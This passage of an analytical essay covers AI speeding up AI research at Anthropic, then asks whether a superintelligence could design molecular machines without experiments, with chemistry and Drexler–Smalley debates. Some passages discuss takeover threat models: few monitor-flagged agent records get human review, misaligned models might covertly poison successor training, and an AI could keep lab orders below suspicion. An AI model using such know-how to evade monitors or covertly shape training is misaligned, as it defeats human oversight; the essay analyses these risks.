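Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase is almost certainly larger than the real gain in productivity. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, as Thomas Kwa of METR notes. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not shorten the development of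 the next model by four years. People must also review code before Anthropic uses it, and this review has become a bottleneck.

Staff estimates have a different weakness, which is that they may overstate productivity gains. METR (2026) found that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, although nobody knows how much larger. The October polls were especially imprecise because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program.

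Even so, a twelvefold gain for researchers and a doubling for the company could both be roughly right, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more chips and find better software. If each had contributed half of past progress, and the supply of chips kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

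In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must increase 4 to 9 times at the start of the speed-up. A faster pace uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the increase must be larger, perhaps 10 times. This calculation depends on the model's assumptions and on METR's estimate, so its agreement with the staff polls only weakly confirms either result.

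### A faster pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

If AI doubled the speed of research but then sped it up no further, each year would bring two years of progress, but the pace would stop rising. The year METR examined doesn't show whether AI's role in its own development could keep the pace rising by itself, because the company's computing power was still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it didn't show that progress would have accelerated with no growth in computing power.

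Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks one part of the self-improvement loop is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in AI capability brought a large rise in useful research labour. The speed-up is also evidence against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent any large gain from extra labour. That shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before but "far from inevitable". Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

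The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds more sharply. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI will probably surpass the best human researchers so clearly that a company would rather keep the AI than the researchers. METR's report was the largest single influence on this forecast, so the forecast is not independent evidence that METR is right.

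### What researchers expected

AI researchers disagreed about the self-improvement loop before most of these measurements existed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses and non-profits.

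Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, on which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. They differed over what would happen next. Researchers at the companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. The participants also disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response, but almost all favoured making companies more open.

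The sample is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations, some of them from a training programme in AI safety, and others had published on self-improvement. The split between companies and universities is harder to attribute to this selection. Possible explanations include that company researchers see unreleased systems and that they work among people who expect those systems to transform the world.

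Many participants expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. The paper's abstract reports 17 of 25, but its results section reports half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for secrecy. Ten pointed out that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Ten also saw pressure to release models, because companies need revenue and investors. Anthropic now sells access to Claude while its staff also work with models that outsiders have not seen.

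### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, it is a program that rewrites the code it thinks with and becomes more intelligent. Bostrom's seed AI starts with more human help but soon takes over its own improvement. In both cases, the same system makes the improvements and benefits from them.

At Anthropic, many copies of Claude write code and run experiments to help develop the next model. This work does not make the copies themselves more intelligent. People choose most of the goals, approve the code and decide which results to trust. The company then trains the next model in data centres, which can take months. If anything improves itself in this process, it is the whole company, including its models, staff, chips and money.

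Salvaggio doubts that the models could close this loop alone. Agents that share the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, so something has to supply variety and tell them when to change course. People mostly do that now. An automatic score can replace them on tasks with checkable answers, but research also involves deciding which questions to ask. Salvaggio does not rule out automating this part, and models have made some progress on Anthropic's tests of research judgment. Until then, AI can greatly speed up the research but cannot continue it unaided.

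This process gives people more chances to intervene than a program rewriting itself on one computer would. A months-long training run needs electricity, chips and staff, and a company or government can stop it. However, staff already see only a small part of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them.

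The difference also affects the story's premise about goals. A program that edits its own code could try to leave its goals unchanged, but a model that helps build a successor would have to pass its goals on through a training process that people designed to produce other goals. Agent-4 does this in *AI 2027*, and Chan and colleagues warn that real systems with bad goals could "poison" the development of their successors in the same way. To succeed, such a model would have to influence the training without the staff or the monitors noticing.

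## How much can be designed without experiments

An AI company can test most software ideas on its own computers, but a molecular machine has to be made before anyone can see whether it works. Yudkowsky's 2008 timetable allows at most two orders of proteins, so the AI must get the design almost right before the first proteins arrive. The scenario's speed therefore depends on how much a very intelligent designer could work out in advance from theory and existing data.

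### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the boldest claim for thought without experiments in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars start to flicker, one per second. The flickers encode a picture, about four million bits long, of a world with different physics. Another picture follows every ten years, and by the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see. The senders turn out to be not very bright, and so slow that half a billion years for the humans is three days for them. In that time humanity takes over their world by getting onto their internet, solving their version of protein folding and persuading one of them to mix some vials that came in the mail.

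Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He accepts that, on average, one bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But twenty ideal bits would be enough to pick one theory out of a million, and a video contains far more than twenty.

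Yudkowsky's standard for efficient use of data is Solomonoff induction, a formal procedure that tests every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. It needs infinite computing power, so it shows what could be inferred from the data in principle, not what a real machine could infer. Webcam footage of a falling apple is also poor evidence for general relativity. Over a fall of one metre, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by something like one part in 10<sup>16</sup>, which no webcam could record. An AI might still think of Einstein's theory because it is elegant, but Yudkowsky says only that it would be a live hypothesis, perhaps not the leading one, and choosing a particular protein to order requires more certainty than that.

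A real AI could read about general relativity and quantum mechanics online, so it would not have to discover physics from a webcam. The humans in the story likewise learn from the senders' physics papers before they design anything. The harder problem is to calculate from these known laws what a particular machine will do.

### The case for a short delay

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a milder claim in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, one of the online resources for their 2025 book. They accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology a thousand times faster, because some experiments take as long as they take. But they expect the delay to be much smaller than most people assume, since a clever reasoner can:

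- find the answer in old data and skip the test;
- replace a slow test with a faster one;
- run many quick, unreliable tests side by side;
- combine several tests into one and untangle the results afterwards;
- build equipment that does experiments faster, such as a bacterium that takes instructions by radio;
- build something that works whichever of its best guesses is right.

Engineers have used the last method. The first GPS satellites, they write, carried two clock programs, one that allowed for relativity and one that did not. That case involved one uncertainty with two possible answers, but twenty such uncertainties have about a million combinations. A designer can cover the uncertainties one at a time if they concern separate parts, but not if the parts affect each other, as neighbouring parts of a molecule usually do.

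Their other main example is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods. This shows that people can remove bottlenecks in laboratory work. But the project still took thirteen years, and researchers spent part of that time developing the better methods.

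Einstein is a stronger example. He completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first tested it during a solar eclipse in 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. Careful thinkers could therefore have accepted it before the eclipse test. They could do so only because astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit very precisely, so the example supports the first item on the list only where somebody has already collected the right data.

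### One equation and too many electrons

Simulation is the most obvious substitute for an experiment. Nearly all of chemistry follows from the Schrödinger equation, which for a molecule at rest is

ĤΨ = EΨ

Ψ (psi) is the wavefunction, which describes all the molecule's electrons together, and E is their total energy. Ĥ, the Hamiltonian, adds up the electrons' energy of motion, their attraction to the atomic nuclei and their repulsion from each other. Someone who can calculate E for different arrangements of atoms can tell which molecules are stable and which reactions will happen.

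The repulsion makes the equation hard to solve. Each electron responds to all the others, so Ψ depends on three coordinates for every electron. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, describing Ψ takes 1,000 numbers for one electron and a million for two. For the 28 electrons in a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, it takes 10<sup>84</sup>, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

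Density functional theory, or DFT, gets around this by working with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are, and in principle it determines the lowest energy exactly. But one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact formula. Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), arguing in *Position* for machine learning in quantum chemistry, report that chemists have devised more than 400 approximations to it without converging on the right one. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) calls it the "principal uncontrolled approximation" in practical simulations. Uncontrolled means that the calculation itself gives no reliable sign of how wrong it is.

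The errors can be large even for simple crystals. The simplest version of DFT often gives less than half the true band gap, the energy an electron needs before a material can conduct. A method called GW takes more computation and does much better, but when van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev tested it in 2006, its band gap for diamond was still off by about 8 percent.

### The price of accuracy

Chemists who need more accurate energies often use coupled-cluster theory. It starts by assuming that each electron is affected only by the average of the others, then corrects for the way electrons avoid each other in pairs and triples. *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026) describes the usual version, CCSD(T), as chemistry's "gold standard". Its errors are often about 1 kilocalorie per mole or less, a level known as chemical accuracy. But the computation it requires grows as the seventh power of the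 size of the system, N<sup>7</sup>, compared with N<sup>3</sup> for ordinary density functional theory (DFT).

Doubling the system therefore makes a CCSD(T) calculation 128 times as expensive and a DFT calculation 8 times as expensive. The table shows what happens if both start at one hour. (In reality DFT would start far lower.)

| Size of the system | Cost grows as N<sup>3</sup> | Cost grows as N<sup>7</sup> |
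|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 times | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 4 times | 2.7 days | 1.9 years |
| 10 times | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 100 times | 114 years | 11 billion years |

Faster computers help surprisingly little. A million times as much computing power allows a system 100 times as large if computing time grows as the third power of system size, but only about 7 times as large if it grows as the seventh. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes one of Drexler's proposed gears, which has about 3,500 atoms. If the calculation for a molecule of 35 atoms took an hour, the gear, with 100 times as many atoms, would take the time shown in the bottom row of the table.

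An engineer doesn't need to model a whole gear this way. They can use the computationally intensive method for the few dozen atoms where bonds form or break, and a mechanical model that takes much less computation for the stiff parts around them. Sargsyan and Hsu add that newer versions of CCSD(T) need substantially less computation because they take advantage of how little distant electrons affect each other. But Sargsyan and Hsu consider CCSD(T) unreliable in some cases, including when bonds break. *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026) also notes that the method's remaining errors are not always negligible.

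Small errors in energy matter because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold. An error of 3 kilocalories per mole changes it more than a hundredfold, which could make an unwanted side reaction look harmless.

Simulating how molecules move adds to the computation required. The simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), while many proteins take milliseconds to fold. Simulating one millisecond takes a trillion steps, which would take more than 30,000 years at one second of computing per step.

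### Models that learn the chemistry

Machine learning has begun to change the trade-off between accuracy and computing time. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, introduced Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that replaces the unknown term in DFT. Its average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole on a broad test of chemistry without transition metals. This is lower than the error of the best widely used "hybrid" functionals, which require more computation, and Skala's computing time still grows only as N<sup>3</sup>. *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* instead uses a network to predict the central quantities of a coupled-cluster calculation from a much faster calculation.

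These models support the claim that thought can replace some experiments. Skala's makers trained it mainly on about 400,000 energy differences that they had calculated with accurate methods rather than measured, and its accuracy improved as they added data. An AI with plenty of computing power could produce far more such data. The elements covered by the tests include carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, which make up Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria.

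But 2.8 is still well above the target of about 1. Skala also uses a standard correction for dispersion, the weak attraction between molecules that are not bonded to each other, rather than learning it. Dispersion helps proteins hold their shape and would affect how the parts of a tiny machine stick or slide. Luise and colleagues write that computer screening still sends too many candidate molecules and materials to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

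A learned model can also fail without warning on unfamiliar chemistry. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026), which tests Skala on molecules in excited states, stresses that such models must be checked carefully outside the area they were trained on. Sargsyan and Hsu cite a comparison of 128 hand-made functionals in which predicted energies kept improving over the decades, while predicted electron densities got worse after about 2000. The functionals were partly getting the right energies for the wrong reasons, so it is dangerous to rely on them when designing machines unlike anything in the tests.

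### Proofs that a problem is hard

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, seems to give critics a more permanent barrier. Finding the lowest energy of an arbitrary quantum system is QMA-complete, which roughly means it is among the hardest problems whose answers a quantum computer could check quickly. Even quantum computers probably can't solve it efficiently in every case. The general mathematical form of protein folding is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems that most experts consider intractable.

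Such results concern the worst case. An engineer chooses which molecules to build and can avoid the intractable ones, as Drexler argued about proteins in 1981. Real molecules also have structure that a program can exploit. For example, atoms interact mostly with their neighbours, and moving an atom slightly usually changes the energy only slightly. Sargsyan and Hsu point out that nobody knows whether the molecules chemists care about are as hard as the general problem.

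The belief that certain problems must take exponential time has also become less secure. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, requires time that grows exponentially with n, the number of variables. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n). Critics who treated the hypothesis as a law can no longer rely on it, and because an AI found the algorithm, it is a little easier to imagine an AI finding better algorithms for chemistry.

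The new algorithm is still far too slow for large problems. With a million variables, √log n is only about 3.7, so the exponent falls from a million to about 270,000, ignoring constant factors. The refutation also doesn't affect CCSD(T), whose running time was already polynomial. That running time grows as N<sup>7</sup>, but no theorem shows that useful accuracy requires this scaling. An AI might therefore find a faster method, but it could not get one from a result about 3-SAT.

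### Getting it right the first time

Even perfect software needs an accurate description of what it is simulating. The band gap of a real piece of silicon depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, and solving the equation for pure silicon does not reveal them. *That Alien Message* concedes that a bit provides no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. To predict how its machine will behave in a real beaker, an AI needs information about the water, the contaminants and the person doing the mixing.

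*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* bases the main objection to the mail-order story on the lack of this kind of data. It argues that an experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have studied every component and made its behaviour predictable. No such catalogue of parts exists for nanomachines that are not based on biology. The AI would have to order prototypes, learn in detail how they failed and try again, with the help of first-rate laboratories. The essay claims only that people could delay the machines by years, not that the machines are impossible.

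Yudkowsky replied in the comments by extending his point about AlphaFold 2. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of proteins chosen because they fold predictably. AlphaFold 2, a far weaker system, predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general. He argued that if critics were so wrong about what he considered the hardest step, they should not be confident about the next one.

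This is a good reply to arguments from the general difficulty of a problem, but a weaker one to arguments about missing data. AlphaFold 2 trained on the protein structures that laboratories had published by the end of April 2018, the product of decades of experiments. Sargsyan and Hsu cite an analysis that attributes AlphaFold 2's success to recognising folds from an already nearly complete library of known shapes. Nobody has such a library for machines made of diamond-like material, since laboratories have barely managed the first steps of building them.

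Proteins are therefore the most promising place for an AI to start, because it could use the measured structures. Yudkowsky's plan does begin with proteins. But a protein's shape alone does not show how it will interact with other molecules, and a design that combines many predictions also combines their errors. If a machine had 100 parts and each had a 90 percent chance of working the first time, the machine would work about once in 38,000 attempts.

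Redundancy could greatly improve those odds. Suppose each version of a part had only an even chance of working, but the AI ordered ten versions of each part and the machine needed only one of them to work. The chance of having a working version of all 100 parts would then be about 91 percent. This assumes that the versions fail independently, but they could all fail if they relied on the same mistaken model of how water behaves near a surface.

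Other commenters on the essay defend robust design more generally. Engineers do not predict every swirl in a water pipe, because the pipe delivers water whatever the swirls do. One commenter quotes Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, which points out that people built bridges long before they could calculate stresses. The same passage also supports the critics. Drexler writes that knowledge of molecules and materials still comes mostly from empirical studies, and that nobody calculates the strength of a grade of steel, because engineers look it up or pull a sample until it breaks.

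Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession in the online supplement to their book. They discuss a theoretical design for an artificial red blood cell and say that a first idea for such a new and complex object is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". They correctly argue that one failed design does not make a technology impossible. But the likelihood of problems in a first design also counts against a timetable in which the AI has only one or two attempts.

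AI's recent successes in mathematics are weak evidence that it can overcome this difficulty. A program can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI can discard a million bad attempts and know when it has a good one, without any experiments. A simulation of a molecular machine gives an answer just as quickly, but the AI can check that answer only with an experiment, or with a simulation that experiments have already shown to be reliable for that kind of machine.

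### How long the physical work takes

If one attempt is not enough, the timetable depends on how many rounds of experiments the AI needs and how long each takes. Fast thinking would let the AI plan each order very well, but it would not speed up delivery.

Running independent experiments in parallel saves a lot of time. An AI can test 1,000 designs at once to find the one that works. It can't do this with successive generations of machines, because the first generation has to build the second. If the AI needs three generations and ten rounds of testing for each, the work takes seven months at one week per round, or two and a half years at one month per round. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how a modest number of failures turns a week into months or years, which is still very fast compared with most human technologies. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* proposes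 that researchers make estimates like this for specific technologies.

Better equipment could shorten each round of experiments. Automated laboratories and capable robots would reduce the AI's dependence on people, as the essay on nanobots acknowledges. The radio-controlled bacterium that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest might reduce a round from days to minutes. But the bacterium would be a new organism, and somebody would first have to design, build and test it with slower methods.

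Parallel work also makes the project easier to notice. Suppose each order had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making somebody suspicious. Over thirty rounds with one order each, the AI would have a 97 percent chance of escaping suspicion. With 100 orders in every round, that chance would fall to about 5 percent. An AI that needs secrecy may therefore have to work more slowly than its intelligence would allow, or do its experiments inside a project its makers have approved.

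## Molecular assemblers: the design, the objections and the laboratory record

Most of the case that assemblers are possible comes from one book, Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. It covers heat, friction, bearings, motors, mechanical computers and whole factories. Only the last two of its sixteen chapters discuss how engineers might use existing tools to build the first assembler. Critics have attacked both the machines' chemistry and the lack of a clear path to building them. For decades neither side had much laboratory evidence, but in 2026 a Canadian company published experiments that bear directly on the dispute.

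### Building with a molecular arm

Drexler's basic operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds at chosen places by mechanically pressing and pulling molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift around in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide in the right way. In mechanosynthesis, a tiny arm would bring them together:

1. The arm picks up a tool, a molecule with a reactive fragment at its tip. The fragment might be a pair of carbon atoms.
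2. The arm moves the tip to a chosen site on the object under construction. This happens in a vacuum, so that the fragment has nothing else to react with.
3. The arm presses the fragment against the site until a bond forms.
4. The arm pulls back. The bond between the tool and the fragment breaks, and the fragment stays on the object.

The last step is delicate because a chemical bond holds the fragment to the tool. Pulling the tool away has to break that bond while leaving the new one intact.

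GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance that *Nanosystems* claims for such devices. Each would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond, and perform more than a million operations a second. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes Drexler's arm as 30 nanometres wide and 100 nanometres long, with 49 parts besides the base. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, also by Freitas, says the arm contains about 4 million atoms, excluding its base and controls. Drexler calculated that at room temperature in a vacuum, the arm might react with the wrong end of a carbon-carbon double bond only once in 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

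That error rate depends on how stiff the arm is. At room temperature all its atoms vibrate, so the tip wanders around the position where the controller puts it. The typical displacement in any one direction is

u = √(k<sub>B</sub>T / s)

where T is the temperature above absolute zero, k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and s is the stiffness, the force needed to push the tip aside by one unit of distance. Suppose an operation fails whenever the tip strays 0.1 nanometres towards a wrong atom. The table shows how often this would happen at room temperature.

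| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 2 million |
| 25 | 0.013 | 1 in 250 trillion |

An error rate near Drexler's is therefore physically reasonable for a very stiff arm. But if the arm's stiffness were 10 newtons per metre instead of 25, errors would be about a hundred million times as common. This sensitivity to stiffness is the main reason for building with diamond-like materials, which are among the stiffest known. The base, the frame and the object must be stiff too. Freitas and Merkle compare a machine with too much play in it to a person with Parkinson's disease trying to repair a wristwatch.

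### From one arm to a factory

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. One arm placing a million atoms a second would take 1.6 trillion years to assemble it. *Nanosystems* proposes a factory that makes a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. At one atom per operation and the same speed, that would take about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> devices. If each had 8 million atoms, including its supports, together they would weigh less than a gram. Most of the factory would consist of conveyors, power supplies, cooling and the larger machines that join small parts.

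Drexler calls the joining process convergent assembly. The smallest machines make blocks, larger ones join the blocks into bigger blocks, and so on. If every part consisted of a thousand smaller parts, ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to a car.

In 2015 Drexler gave Open Philanthropy a rough calculation of how fast such a factory could work. If a conveyor moves at 10 centimetres a second and carries molecules one nanometre apart, 100 million molecules pass a given point every second, and each could react there. He cut this to one million a second to allow for everything else in the factory. Even at that rate, a metre-sized factory with enough energy and cooling could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. The fast doubling in the takeover stories therefore follows from the machines' small size, but only if each machine works nearly as fast and as reliably as he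 calculated.

Even an error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> would leave about 50 billion misplaced atoms in a kilogram. Large products would need spare parts that take over when others fail, and *Nanosystems* includes sections on redundancy and on subsystems that stop when they detect a fault. Small machines could be built less accurately. Drexler sketched a minimal assembler of about 20 million atoms and 100 moving parts, floating in a liquid that would supply its raw materials. Freitas and Merkle report that it could tolerate one error in 10<sup>8</sup> operations. At one operation per atom, about four in five copies would contain no errors.

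### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel prize for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of pure carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he raised two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, with no room for all the fingers needed to control them. The "sticky fingers" problem, as *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* explains, is that atoms will stick to the manipulator and not come off where the builder wants them.

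Drexler answered in an open letter, and the two men exchanged three more. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed all four letters. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so they need no separate handling. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's own protein-building machines, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

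Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. He argued that assemblers using something like an enzyme would need water, and so couldn't make anything that is unstable in water. Biology makes neither steel nor silicon crystals. Assemblers that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He also asked how an assembler would detect and correct its mistakes.

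Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would do the work that water and random motion do in a cell. Because the machine would control which molecules meet, it would avoid most unwanted reactions, and it could hold the right molecules together while they vibrated trillions of times a second. Computers and spare parts would deal with errors. If pressing two molecules together gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the tool, the angle or the target. Chemists already make diamond from hot gas, so carbon chemistry does not always need water.

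Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that chemistry is as subtle as love, and that one can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that the atoms in a reaction must follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and that an arm that moves in only a few directions can't guide them along it. He accepted that pushing would cause some reaction, but usually not the right one. He thought the reactions that would work reliably formed "a very, very short list".

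By the end, Smalley and Drexler disagreed about less than the tone of their letters suggests. Smalley's "fingers" objection applied to a machine that nobody had designed, and his claim about water was too general. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) notes, for example, that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment. But Drexler could not show that the reactions on his list were enough to build a factory. They could not have settled that by letter, because it depends on how particular molecules behave when a machine presses them together.

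### Heat, friction and unstable surfaces

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, made a more detailed case in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). He wrote that Drexler's approach does not contradict any physical law, but is "the least likely to deliver results" of the routes to complex nanoscale machines. Engineers can't simply shrink ordinary machines because, at that scale, water acts like an extremely thick fluid, molecules constantly hit objects from all sides, and surfaces attract each other so strongly that a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

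Jones also disputed Drexler's view, which Yudkowsky and Soares share, that engineers should easily improve on cells. He argued that cells are soft for good reasons, since their machines use random motion to move things around and sticky surfaces to assemble themselves. This objection is strongest against machines that operate in the open, such as Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria, which must work in air and then in blood. A factory sealed in a vacuum would avoid the thick liquid and the battering, though its own parts would still vibrate.

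The following year Jones set out specific research problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog:

- **Shape.** Parts of this size are nearly all surface, and surfaces often rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters grow a skin of graphite-like carbon. Many of the proposed gears also have strained bonds, which makes rearrangement more likely.
- **Vibration.** Drexler had calculated how far the tip of one arm would wander. Jones accepted that the result could be smaller than an atom, but wanted simulations of a complicated mechanism in which the supports wobble too.
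- **Friction.** Where he could compare them with simulations, Drexler's estimates of friction turned out to be much too low. A factory with a vast internal area would heat up, and heat would make its parts less stable.
- **Power.** *Nanosystems* gives only the outline of an electric motor. To work, the motor needs gaps of very precise width between parts that are vibrating.
- **Contamination.** The machinery has to take in raw materials while keeping out nearly every molecule of water and oxygen. The pumps in living cells are not nearly selective enough.
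- **The path.** Drexler wanted to start with soft machines in water and finish with hard machines in a vacuum. Jones could not see how one would lead to the other.

Some of these points have partial answers. In *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant replies that adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond with hydrogen on its surface, can melt at 270°C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. This shows that a small, compact piece of diamond can keep its shape, but a strained gear with thousands of atoms might not. The same participant notes that microscopes already position atoms precisely at room temperature despite vibration. However, those microscopes have large, rigid frames, while Drexler's arm would stand on a base as small as itself.

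Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he expected a gradual transition away from machines that work in liquid. Builders would add mechanical transport to machines that still worked in liquid, and use less and less liquid as they learned to do without it. At an intermediate stage, a machine might control a molecule's position and let random motion turn it the right way round. He said he had not written extensively about the transition. The transition matters more than the other five problems for the mail-order story, in which an AI starts with proteins in a beaker and has to reach diamond.

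### "Cannot be reliably predicted"

The US Congress asked the National Academies to judge whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible. Their 2006 report concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It neither identified a specific flaw in Drexler's calculations nor endorsed them. The committee found his ideas hard to evaluate because so few of the central ones had been demonstrated. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which engineers later put into practice, and to then-current studies of space elevators, which have not been built.

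The report also pointed out that a calculation can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but this "does not tell one how to build it". Making solid objects with strong bonds in three dimensions might be easy with the right tools, but those tools are themselves such objects.

The committee recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. The Foresight Institute read this as encouragement in *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, while others saw a polite refusal to take sides. Nine years later GiveWell still found no consensus. Most of the people it interviewed thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Jones remained sceptical about getting from soft machines to hard ones, and the physicist Philip Moriarty thought the method would work only with a limited range of materials.

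### Ten months on diamond

Meanwhile, in the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle set up the Nanofactory Collaboration to pursue the goal directly. Their plan had four stages. Researchers would first place carbon atoms on diamond with a mechanical tool, then build complex structures that way, then run many tools side by side, and finally build a factory that could make another factory. Freitas and Merkle expected to finish the first three stages by 2023.

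Nearly all the project's publications were theoretical. One line of work concerned a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool consisted of three fused adamantane cages, with germanium or silicon atoms at the two corners that held the carbon pair. Calculations showed that the pair would readily bond to the surface, but that when the tool pulled away, pulling the pair off again took less energy than leaving it behind. In simulated trials the germanium version failed four times out of five and the silicon version failed every time. A later paper from the project reported that the tool placed the pair reliably in a better simulation, and such a large disagreement about a single step illustrates the limits of simulation.

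The calculations also showed that the tools could ruin each other. Two tools that met tip to tip would fuse, and a tool could tear hydrogen atoms from its neighbour's surface. A factory with trillions of tools would have to keep them apart, which is possible but complicates the machinery.

In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a full set of proposed tools. According to the web page *molecular manufacturing*, their paper gives reaction sequences for building diamond and fullerenes, and a way to make the simplest tools with ordinary equipment and then use them to make the rest. The paper partly answered the National Academies' complaint that there was no research plan, because it specified reactions that an experimenter could try.

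Only one experimental team, Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham, tried to test the carbon-placement proposal. Moriarty had criticised the proposal in 2004 but thought it deserved a test. His team started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but obtained only a few images of the surface, which were too blurred for aiming a tool or telling whether it had worked.

The obstacle was practical, and no calculation of reaction energies would have revealed it. A microscope's tip keeps losing its atomic sharpness. On silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface restores it, but diamond is harder than the tip, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, while heating silicon to about 1,200°C and cooling it routinely gives large flat areas. Moriarty's group switched to silicon and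 learned to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth by mechanical force alone. This was mechanical chemistry, but it added no atoms to the surface.

The project faded in the early 2010s. As late as 2023, a sceptic could fairly point out that the effort to build a nanofactory had never placed even a few carbon atoms by mechanical force. That no longer describes the laboratory record well, though the experiments that changed it did not use diamond.

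### Carbon on silicon

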